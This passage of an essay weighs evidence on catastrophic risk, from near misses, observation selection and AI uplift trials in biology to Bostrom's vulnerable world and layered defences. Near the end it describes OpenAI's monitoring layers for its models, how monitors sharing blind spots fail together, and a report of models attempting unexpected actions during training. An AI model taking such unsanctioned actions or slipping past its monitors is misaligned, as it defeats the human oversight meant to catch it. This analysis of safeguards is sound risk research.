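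A near miss is therefore reassuring when a safeguard stopped it early, has stopped many others like it and had further safeguards behind it. It is a warning when it got past every safeguard but the last, or when only luck prevented an accident. If people then find and fix the cause, the next fault may be less dangerous than the record suggests. But if managers punish staff for reporting near misses, reports may fall while the plant becomes more dangerous.

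One nuclear close call shows how hard it can be to tell a warning from reassurance. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right; the satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

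The satellites failed that night and the human check worked. But one correct judgement is consistent with a check that fails up to 95 percent of the time, so the incident is much stronger evidence about the satellites than about how other officers would have reacted. Nobody knows how close the incident came to causing a war. Soviet leaders might have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack, and the radar would have shown no missiles.

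On 18 September 2001, a computer virus called Nimda began to spread faster than any before it and left an opening on the machines it infected. An older virus made computers call the American emergency number repeatedly. Geer argues that if somebody had combined the two, emergency telephone services could have failed across the country the next morning, and that luck, rather than any safeguard, prevented this. He concludes that a day without a major attack doesn't make an attack the next day any less likely.

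He is right that the quiet before September 2001 proved little, but his conclusion is too strong. If many people try every day under similar conditions and all fail, their failures do lower a reasonable estimate of the success rate. One can also nearly always imagine a small change that would have made an incident much worse. Such a story shows that a disaster was possible, but estimating how likely it was requires knowing how many people might have thought of the idea and wanted to carry it out.

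### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Some disasters would also destroy anyone who could have recorded them. Because only survivors can look back, they would find no human extinction in their history whether the risk had been high or low, which is known as an observation selection effect.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to argue that survivors tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. If giant asteroids hit half of 1,000 inhabited planets, and only a tenth of the planets hit had survivors, 500 untouched planets and 50 damaged ones would still be inhabited. Astronomers on those 550 planets would find that asteroids had hit about 9 percent of them, although asteroids had hit 50 percent of the original 1,000.

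*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies the idea to fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might destroy the Earth. It criticises attempts to calm these fears by citing the Earth's long survival, because nobody could have observed anything else. It relies instead on when the Earth formed. If natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before there had been much time for a catastrophe. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. This is reassuring about natural events and experiments that only repeat what nature already does, but it doesn't cover new technologies.

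A well-known objection draws on the philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but his survival still needs an explanation, and it is strong evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. In the same way, people can only observe their own survival, but it is still evidence that the risk was low.

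The objection seems convincing for recent technologies. People alive in 1945 could have asked whether nuclear weapons would end humanity, and humanity's survival so far is evidence, just as the prisoner's survival is. If they had thought the annual risk of extinction was equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent, 80 years of survival would lower the chance that the higher figure is right from 50 percent to 31 percent. This is fairly weak evidence, because even at the higher risk humanity would have a 45 percent chance of surviving that long.

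The objection applies less clearly to the distant past. Nobody was waiting to see whether an asteroid would prevent humans from evolving, so no earlier observer could have been surprised by the result. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases.

Observation selection matters much less for disasters that most people would survive. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is ordinary evidence of how likely one is.

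### Could terrorists end humanity?

Kallenborn and Ackerman considered whether terrorists could wipe out humanity or make civilisation collapse worldwide. There can be no record of successes to study, so they examined how strongly attackers would have to want that outcome, how much skill and money they would need to succeed, and how much they would depend on circumstances beyond their control.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that among eight billion people, at least a handful want to destroy humanity. But one person would find this much harder than a group would, and the members of a group would all have to share the aim. Few ideologies lead people to it. They identify three candidates: the beliefs that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it, that nature needs to be rid of people, and that ending all life would end suffering. In the 1970s, for example,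 an American group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members.

The most direct route, building a weapon that could kill everyone or tricking governments into a nuclear war, would take extraordinary knowledge and resources. A second route is to stop other people from preventing a disaster. A few people with explosives might manage to sabotage a rocket built to deflect an asteroid, but this would end humanity only if a huge asteroid was on its way and there was no time to launch another rocket. The third is an ordinary terrorist campaign that happens to distract or weaken governments just when they need to deal with another threat to humanity.

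Each route therefore requires either rare circumstances or a great deal of skill. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists could in theory destroy humanity but are extremely unlikely to do so, at least in the near to medium term.

This is a better reason for reassurance than a clean record, because it explains why attempts should fail. But they don't quantify the likelihood, and they describe their ratings as preliminary. Their conclusion is also about the end of humanity or civilisation, so it doesn't rule out attacks that kill very large numbers of people.

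The conclusion could also change as technology improves. Kallenborn and Ackerman say AI and rapid prototyping may considerably lower the barriers to a direct attack. Better tools would help less with the other two routes, because the attackers would still need another disaster to be on its way.

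## What happens when a dangerous capability reaches more people?

Better tools can change who can attempt something. A tool that makes hard work easier may help a beginner much more than a government laboratory, and there are far more beginners. Researchers have modelled this effect most closely in biology and have recently begun to test it with experiments.

### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

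Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compare the danger from the many people with few resources to the danger from the handful with a lot. The paper's subtitle names biohackers (amateurs who experiment with biology), disgruntled postdocs and bad governments. The model works like this:

1. An actor's power, roughly their resources, follows a power law, so weak actors far outnumber strong ones.
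2. Causing harm takes a certain number of independent steps, and the actor has to succeed at all of them.
3. The chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors nearly always fail and very strong ones nearly always succeed. In between, a little more power makes a big difference.

If each actor in a group tries once, and p is their chance of success at each of n steps, then

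expected successes = number of actors × pⁿ

Suppose a million weak actors each succeed at a step 10 percent of the time, 10,000 middling actors 50 percent, and 100 strong actors 90 percent.

| Steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by middling actors | Successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 10 | 35 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 39 | 43 |
| 6 | 1 | 156 | 53 |
| 4 | 100 | 625 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 73 |
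| 2 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 81 |

With ten steps, strong actors account for almost four successes in five, even though only about one actor in 10,000 is strong. With two steps, weak actors account for about four in five. *Who Should We Fear More* similarly concludes that the likely culprit is powerful when there are many steps, but that weaker actors can quickly become the likelier culprits as the number of steps falls.

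Removing steps also raises the total number of successes, but by very uneven amounts. Going from ten steps to eight less than doubles it, from 45 to 82, while going from four to two raises it about sixteenfold. Someone who saw little effect when the first few steps disappeared could easily underestimate the effect of losing the last few.

In reality, almost nobody tries. If one actor in a million tried in every group, all the numbers would be a million times smaller, but the comparison between groups would stay the same. The groups probably aren't equally willing, though. A government that fears retaliation may hold back where an angry individual wouldn't. If it did attack, the attack might be much worse, but the table wouldn't show this because it counts successes rather than deaths.

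### One very hard step

Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. Montague bases an objection on this in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. He argues that finding out whether a newly designed organism would actually spread in the outside world is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He says this takes repeated, expensive testing that no lone attacker could afford. He doesn't expect AI to help much, because more computing power can't supply the missing data about the environment.

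Montague concludes that only well-funded actors who intend harm could create such an organism. Most governments avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war, so he thinks the most relevant actors are still medium-sized groups such as Aum Shinrikyo.

He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak actors make up most of the danger. But in their model this is true only when few steps remain, so his objection matters mainly for short chains.

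Whether a hard step keeps weak actors out depends on whom it is hard for. If one step in the table's two-step case becomes a thousand times harder for everybody, weak actors have 10 expected successes, middling actors 2.5 and strong actors 0.08. The total danger is far lower, but weak actors still cause most of it.

If strong actors manage the hard step half the time, middling actors once in 10,000 tries and weak actors once in 10 million, then the expected number of successes is 45 for strong actors, 0.5 for middling actors and 0.01 for weak actors. Montague's conclusion requires a step like this, which actors can overcome with money but not with persistence. Expensive testing would be such a step, but he gives no measurements to support his figures for how hard the step is.

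Montague's argument is also about new organisms. He accepts that a known disease such as smallpox is different, but he expects doctors to contain it because they already have vaccines and know how it spreads. That seems a fair reason to fear a known disease less than an unknown one, though, as he says, it doesn't make a known disease harmless.

### How fast could the risk rise?

Sandberg and Nelson's model has no dates, but Shovelain and Turchin (2018) add time in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unfinished draft. They assume that everyone with access to a dangerous technology has the same small chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that the number of people with access grows exponentially as the technology gets cheaper. They conclude that the chance of a catastrophe rises from negligible to near certainty within a few doublings of that number, in a "dangerous decade"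 that could begin in the 2020s.

In their main example, one actor has access at the start, and the number of actors is meant to double every two years. Each actor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.4 percent within ten years and about 99 percent within twenty.

Two mistakes make the estimated risk rise much too fast. The growth formula, e^(0.5t), doubles the number of actors every 1.4 years instead of every two. The calculation also multiplies the current number of actors by all the years that have passed, as if everyone with access in year twenty had had it from the beginning. If the number of actors doubles every two years and each actor is counted only from the time they get access, the chance after twenty years is 2.9 percent.

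The general idea survives the correction. Let H be the expected number of catastrophes so far. The chance that at least one has happened is

1 − e^(−H)

and H roughly doubles each time the number of actors does. For the chance to rise from 1 percent to 99 percent, H has to grow about 460-fold, which takes nearly nine doublings, or eighteen years. The steepest part, from 10 percent to 90, takes about nine years, so "decade" is a reasonable description of that part. The starting risk hardly matters. If it were ten times lower, everything would happen less than seven years later.

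How quickly the risk rises depends heavily on the growth rate and on the assumptions that every new actor is as dangerous as the earlier ones and that defences never improve. Suppose better defences halve each actor's chance of success every four years, while the number of actors still doubles every two. The annual risk then takes about 35 years to rise from 1 percent to 99 percent. If defences improve as fast as access spreads, the annual risk doesn't rise.

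The draft has a second version in which each actor also becomes more dangerous over time, and the chance rises from 2 percent to near certainty in less than a year. I wouldn't rely on that version, because after about three years its formula gives each actor a probability above 100 percent.

Shovelain and Turchin also expect smaller catastrophes to come before the largest ones, and think these might stop technological growth. It seems more likely to me that governments would restrict access after the first serious attack. Either way, the exponential growth would probably end earlier than it does in the model.

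### A trial with 153 beginners

All of these models require an estimate of how much a new tool helps people who couldn't do the work before. For AI, the best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of its kind.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no technical guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally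 screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with language models (5.2 percent of that group) completed it, compared with five people with only the internet (6.6 percent).

There was no sign that AI helped people finish, but very few people did, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for much higher success rates. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group.

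On individual tasks, however, the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. This result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

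Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.3, with an equally wide interval.

### Gains on one step and on the whole chain

Active Site ran the trial, and its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* applies the rule for chains to the three core tasks. If AI made success at each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely, success at all three would be 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as likely.

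But the trial's figure of 1.4 can't simply be cubed, because AI didn't help equally with every task, and someone who is good at one task is likely to be good at the next. If AI helped only with growing cells, raising the success rate from 55 to 69 percent, completing the whole sequence would become only 1.25 times as likely. More than half the internet group could grow cells anyway, and help with a step that beginners can already do makes much less difference than help with the step that stops them.

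The number of steps in the chain also matters. Suppose AI raises the weak actors' success rate per step in the earlier table from 10 percent to 14. With ten steps, each weak actor becomes about 29 times as likely to succeed, but the chance only rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 350 million. With two steps, the chance roughly doubles, from 1 percent to 2, and the million weak actors have almost 10,000 additional successes. Making beginners 29 times as likely to succeed would sound far worse in a report than making them twice as likely, even though it is much less dangerous in this example.

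### Poor hands or poor advice?

The simplest explanation of the trial's results is that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI began to find it less helpful, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a second cause. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One task began with a planning stage that people could do entirely on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a plan that could have worked, although the original count had 56 getting this stage right. Of those 56, 12 finished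 the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). The lower figure had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

The models often gave wrong advice, but the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer make several of those mistakes. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all 60 had chosen a workable plan and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since people who chose a good plan may also have been more careful in the lab. It still suggests that bad advice was part of the barrier, and the part that better models can reduce.

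When the whole task is on a computer, AI already helps beginners a lot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on biology problems that could take up to 13 hours. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models alone often did even better, so people weren't getting the most out of them.

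The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released several generations of better ones. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Later trials may be quicker, but for now the most realistic evidence is always about models that people have largely stopped using.

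### What developers and testers found in 2026

Developers run their own tests to decide when a model needs stronger protections. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes two of these tests, citing a statement by Anthropic. In 2024, the company found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance at basic laboratory procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used the Claude 4 models without their usual protections scored higher and made fewer important errors than those who had only the internet.

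Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. This is a weaker claim than finding that the model would help them. The planning test couldn't have shown that it would, since a real attempt would also take practical knowledge, materials and persistence. In 2026 the company said that in one year its models had reached or passed expert level on some potentially dangerous topics, though they couldn't do research alone at that level. It described the danger as low-probability and high-impact.

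The latest outside test doesn't show a jump. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest flagship model was highly capable in biology, but that its results were a mix of gains and losses compared with earlier models. SecureBio tested only the model itself, so the results don't show how far a beginner would get in a laboratory with its help.

### From test results to a number of deaths

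Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, proposes a way to turn such results into an estimate of risk. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote it for GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. It covers a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group causes an epidemic, and divides it into six questions:

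1. How many people have a given level of training?
2. What share of them could do the laboratory work?
3. How many of those would the authorities or other obstacles still stop?
4. What share of the rest would try in a given year?
5. How likely is an attempt to become an epidemic?
6. How many people would the epidemic kill?

Righetti answers these questions separately for people with biology doctorates and laboratory experience, for science and engineering graduates, and for others, then combines the answers.

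| | Without further help from AI | With an AI that passes both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The second column describes a world with no new safeguards and a future AI that lets another 10 percent of science graduates do the laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. Over ten years, the chance of an epidemic would be about 10 percent, compared with 1.5 percent without such an AI. The expected deaths are an average over many years without an epidemic and a rare year with one, which would kill 2.5 million people by Righetti's central estimate.

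The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumes that the newcomers are less likely to try. Each year, about 0.3 in a million people with biology doctorates would make an attempt, compared with 0.06 in a million graduates, even with AI. Shovelain and Turchin's model doesn't include this difference, which is one reason its risk climbs so steeply.

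The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent interval for the annual chance with AI runs from 0.15 percent to 13 percent, a nearly hundredfold range. Multiplying so many guesses should produce a range this wide. If three of the guesses are each three times too high, the result is 27 times too high.

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) gave their own estimates in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run. Their median was 0.1 percent a year without further AI help and 0.6 percent with it. Their agreement with Righetti's report is somewhat reassuring, but they were reviewing it, so they may have stayed close to figures they had already seen. The laboratory trial is another reason for caution, because forecasters expected beginners to do about twice as well as they actually did with the internet alone,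 and five times as well as they actually did with AI.

The trial gives a rough check on whether the models of mid-2025 had reached Righetti's laboratory threshold, a gain of 10 percentage points. It found a loss of 1.4 points, and with so few successes the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. The models had therefore probably not reached the threshold, especially as the trial was easier than real life in several ways. For example, it supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some tasks.

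### Are the fears exaggerated?

Warnings about amateur biologists long predate chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) calls it a myth that the growth of do-it-yourself biology could offer terrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. It quotes a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and a 2008 article that imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. In the 2025 trial, more than nine in ten beginners failed to complete the core sequence in a professional laboratory, so the sceptics have been right about the timing so far.

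They usually attribute this to tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together very different skills. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing a problem that nobody has described before takes years of experience. Jia et al. accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for beginners but argue that some dangerous outcomes don't require it.

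The trial supports each side in part. Over half of those with only the internet managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This fits Jia and colleagues' claim that single skills are easy to acquire. But hardly anyone managed all three core tasks, which fits the sceptics' claim that beginners can't put the skills together in a couple of months. A longer trial would help to decide between the two claims.

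Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, calls the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to a New York Times analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. He adds that this may change as developers improve AI models built specifically for biological research.

Another complaint is that researchers worry about the wrong people. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the American agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the 2020 model. Hersman and Nelson say the field is "overly focused" on the lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and terrorist groups. They have a point, because the middling actors in the example above lead whenever there are between three and seven steps. But this doesn't mean the total risk is small,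 since Righetti's figures leave out states and other kinds of attack, and adding them would raise the total.

Sceptics are on firmer ground with some of the estimates for the very worst outcomes. One model in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that a biological or chemical attack with ten times as many casualties is about three times as rare, however large it gets. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then

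(5 billion)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

If there is one attack a year, and a disaster on that scale has a one in ten chance of leading to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is about 1 in 700,000. The paper calls this method naive. If attacks ten times as large were five times as rare, which would be hard to rule out with so few large attacks on record, the estimate would be nearly a hundred times smaller.

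The hardest disagreement to settle is about motive. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare and weak mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. If so, attempts will multiply as the skills spread. Righetti's estimates suggest otherwise. If 89,000 people can already do the work and almost none of them try, then we are safe mostly because they aren't interested, and the next million people may be just as uninterested. But if only a few hundred people can do it, we can infer very little from their restraint about how the next million would behave.

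The lack of any such epidemic so far doesn't show which view is right. If the annual chance were 0.15 percent, as Righetti estimates, there would be a 97 percent chance of going twenty years without one. If the annual chance were ten times higher, there would still be a 74 percent chance.

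## What precautions does the argument support?

Governments must choose precautions without knowing whether the world has been safe because few people could cause a catastrophe or because few wanted to. The most far-reaching proposal is motivated by the fear that mass destruction will one day be easy.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

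### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned physics, expelled students would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Nobody could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

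The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilisation moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
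- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

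Easy nukes are one of four kinds of vulnerability. In "safe first strike", a new technology gives powerful states a reason to attack, for example by letting them find and destroy all of an enemy's missile submarines at once. In "worse global warming", millions of people each gain from a slightly harmful action, and the total harm is devastating. In "surprising strangelets", a technology that everyone thought was safe destroys civilisation by accident. A smaller mistake of this kind happened in 1954, when American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to release 4 to 8 megatons and it released 15.

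The argument about repeated attempts fits easy nukes best. The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but if the same five people could release a disease that killed billions, one team would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects stopping all technological development as unrealistic and ruinous, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from technologies that make such destruction easy by only 5 or 10 percent.

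This surprisingly small figure follows from not knowing how many attackers it would take. Suppose it could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If the number of willing attackers falls from 1,000 to 500, this prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the two, and the chance of that is

log₁₀ 2 / 4 ≈ 7.5 percent

The risk therefore falls from 75 percent to 67.5.

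That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officials can send the police to stop it. He calculates that this policing would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance would have to prevent wars between states and make every state police its own people, since an attacker could work from any country that refused.

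Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears to build such a system, because building it would take many years, whereas a blogger could turn a published laboratory result into instructions for mass destruction within days. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits that this could make oppression more likely. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and he doesn't judge whether the reasons against doing so are stronger.

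### Could the remedy be worse?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have caused many of the deadliest events in history, often within their own borders. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because anyone who captured it would control everything.

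The arithmetic of repeated attempts applies to such a government too. Suppose that civilisation otherwise faces a 10 percent chance of devastation over a century, and that the new government removes this risk completely. If the government has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing a similar disaster itself, the chance over the century is 18 percent, and the world is worse off. To reduce the total risk, it would have to keep its own below about 0.1 percent a year, and nobody has evidence that a world government could do so.

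Bostrom replies that the designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone uses the system. He adds that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would rush through after an attack. This is a good reason to start early only if governments would build such a system anyway.

False alarms are another serious problem. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, there are about 8,000 in the world. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else would accuse about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even to meet that standard, the system would have to cut its false alarm rate to 0.01 percent.

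The essay's other main objection is that progress produces defences too. Better vaccines and protective equipment could guard people against an engineered disease without surveillance of the public. If every dangerous technology has such an antidote, faster progress can shorten the time people are exposed. Suppose a weapon arrives ten years before its antidote, and the risk of catastrophe in between is 2 percent a year, or 18 percent in total. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the total risk falls to just under 10 percent.

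But an antidote also has to be made and delivered, and factories and clinics may not speed up along with research. Bostrom can also reply that some dangers may have no antidote, and he suspects that nuclear weapons are one of them. A million harmless inventions need not include one that stops a particular disease, so the rarity of black balls among inventions doesn't establish the essay's claim that antidotes must be plentiful.

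The two sides disagree less about what to do first. The essay accepts that moderately stricter international policing of the riskiest technologies could help, and Bostrom suggests that starting with such partial measures may be prudent.

### Measures aimed at one step

A precaution doesn't have to guard against every possible black ball. It can also break one step of the argument.

Tracking the trends that lead to a threshold makes surprise less likely. For example, following the range of aeroplanes would have helped to predict the 1919 jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. But Bostrom points out that assessing a risk lowers it only if it leads to some other measure, so people need to decide in advance what they will do when the trend reaches a given level.

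Testing in small increments, with a safety margin, keeps people from crossing the threshold unprepared. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, base Google DeepMind's plans on this idea. Because they expect no large jumps in general ability while computing power and research effort grow gradually, they think developers can test their methods on each new model and prepare only for the next few steps. They have to prepare before there is clear evidence of danger, however, so the alarm should sound well below the dangerous level:

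alarm level = dangerous level − measurement error − monthly growth × (months between tests + months to prepare)

Suppose the dangerous level is 100, the measurement error is 5 and capability grows by 5 points a month. If tests take place every two months and new safeguards take four months to build, the alarm should sound at 65. If growth doubles to 10 points a month, it should sound at 35. More frequent tests can offset only part of this drop, because the safeguards still take four months to build. Shah and colleagues think AI progress could speed up drastically, and suggest that AI may have to take over some of the safety work so that people still have time to react. The method fails if capability rises in a single step by more than the gap between the alarm and the dangerous level.

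Limiting access reduces the number of attempts. Bostrom suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. They could also require background checks in some laboratories. Such limits should work best while a technology still needs specialists and special equipment. The Enlightenment essay warns that they may mostly stop people with peaceful aims. Companies that want cheaper fuel for nuclear power would obey a ban on a new way to enrich uranium, but a hostile state that wanted bombs might not.

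The argument also assumes that one success does all the damage. Removing shared weaknesses makes this less likely. If every hospital uses the same program, one flaw can shut them all down, but if they use several different programs, some will keep working. Better air filters can also limit the damage. If each patient with a new disease would infect 1.5 others, filters that prevent 40 percent of infections reduce this to 0.9, so one release causes about ten cases on average instead of a large epidemic. Keeping copies of important data helps with recovery. Both air filters and copies of data help regardless of who attacks or when, as long as someone is left to recover.

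### Several barriers with one flaw

Most good defences combine several barriers. If three barriers each stop 90 percent of attempts and fail independently, the share that gets through all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

But suppose one attempt in twenty exploits a flaw that all three barriers share, such as a common password. Each barrier may still stop 90 percent of attempts overall, so testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the problem. About 50 attempts in 1,000 would get through all three. Even if only one attempt in a hundred exploits the flaw, about 11 in 1,000 would get through.

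Adding a fourth barrier with the same flaw would leave the figure at about 50. A fourth barrier that stopped 90 percent of attempts and didn't share the flaw would cut it to 5. Attackers also look for shared flaws. If one attacker publishes the password, everyone can use it, and the first three barriers may then stop almost nobody.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layers of this kind. The company trains its models to behave as intended, confines them to isolated environments, blocks dangerous actions and monitors what they do. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that one layer of the monitoring looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other AI models then review its reasoning and actions, and a person can intervene if they find a problem.

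The number of layers matters less than whether they fail together. If the reviewing models have the same blind spots as the model they are monitoring, adding more will help little. For a similar reason, Shah and colleagues recommend that the people who try to break a safeguard not be the people who built it.

### Did OpenAI's thresholds give enough warning?

The capability thresholds that AI developers set for themselves test alarms and safety margins in practice. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework sets out how the company evaluates dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it needs before releasing more capable models.

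Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* dates the first "High" rating for cyber capability to 5 February 2026. Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after tests over the previous few days.

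The company confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model with this rating, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-protected systems and without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

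The company therefore had almost four weeks between the warning and the release, which was enough time to add protections and keep the strongest cyber tools from most users. It also acted when it could no longer rule out the higher level, instead of waiting for proof, which is a sensible way to allow for measurement error.

OpenAI says that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards while the company is still building it, but the warning from the tests came when Astra already existed. The High rating in February could have served as an earlier warning, giving the company six months to prepare, but its preparations were clearly unfinished. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described urgent work on monitoring and containment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported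 on the same day that the company was rewriting the framework itself.

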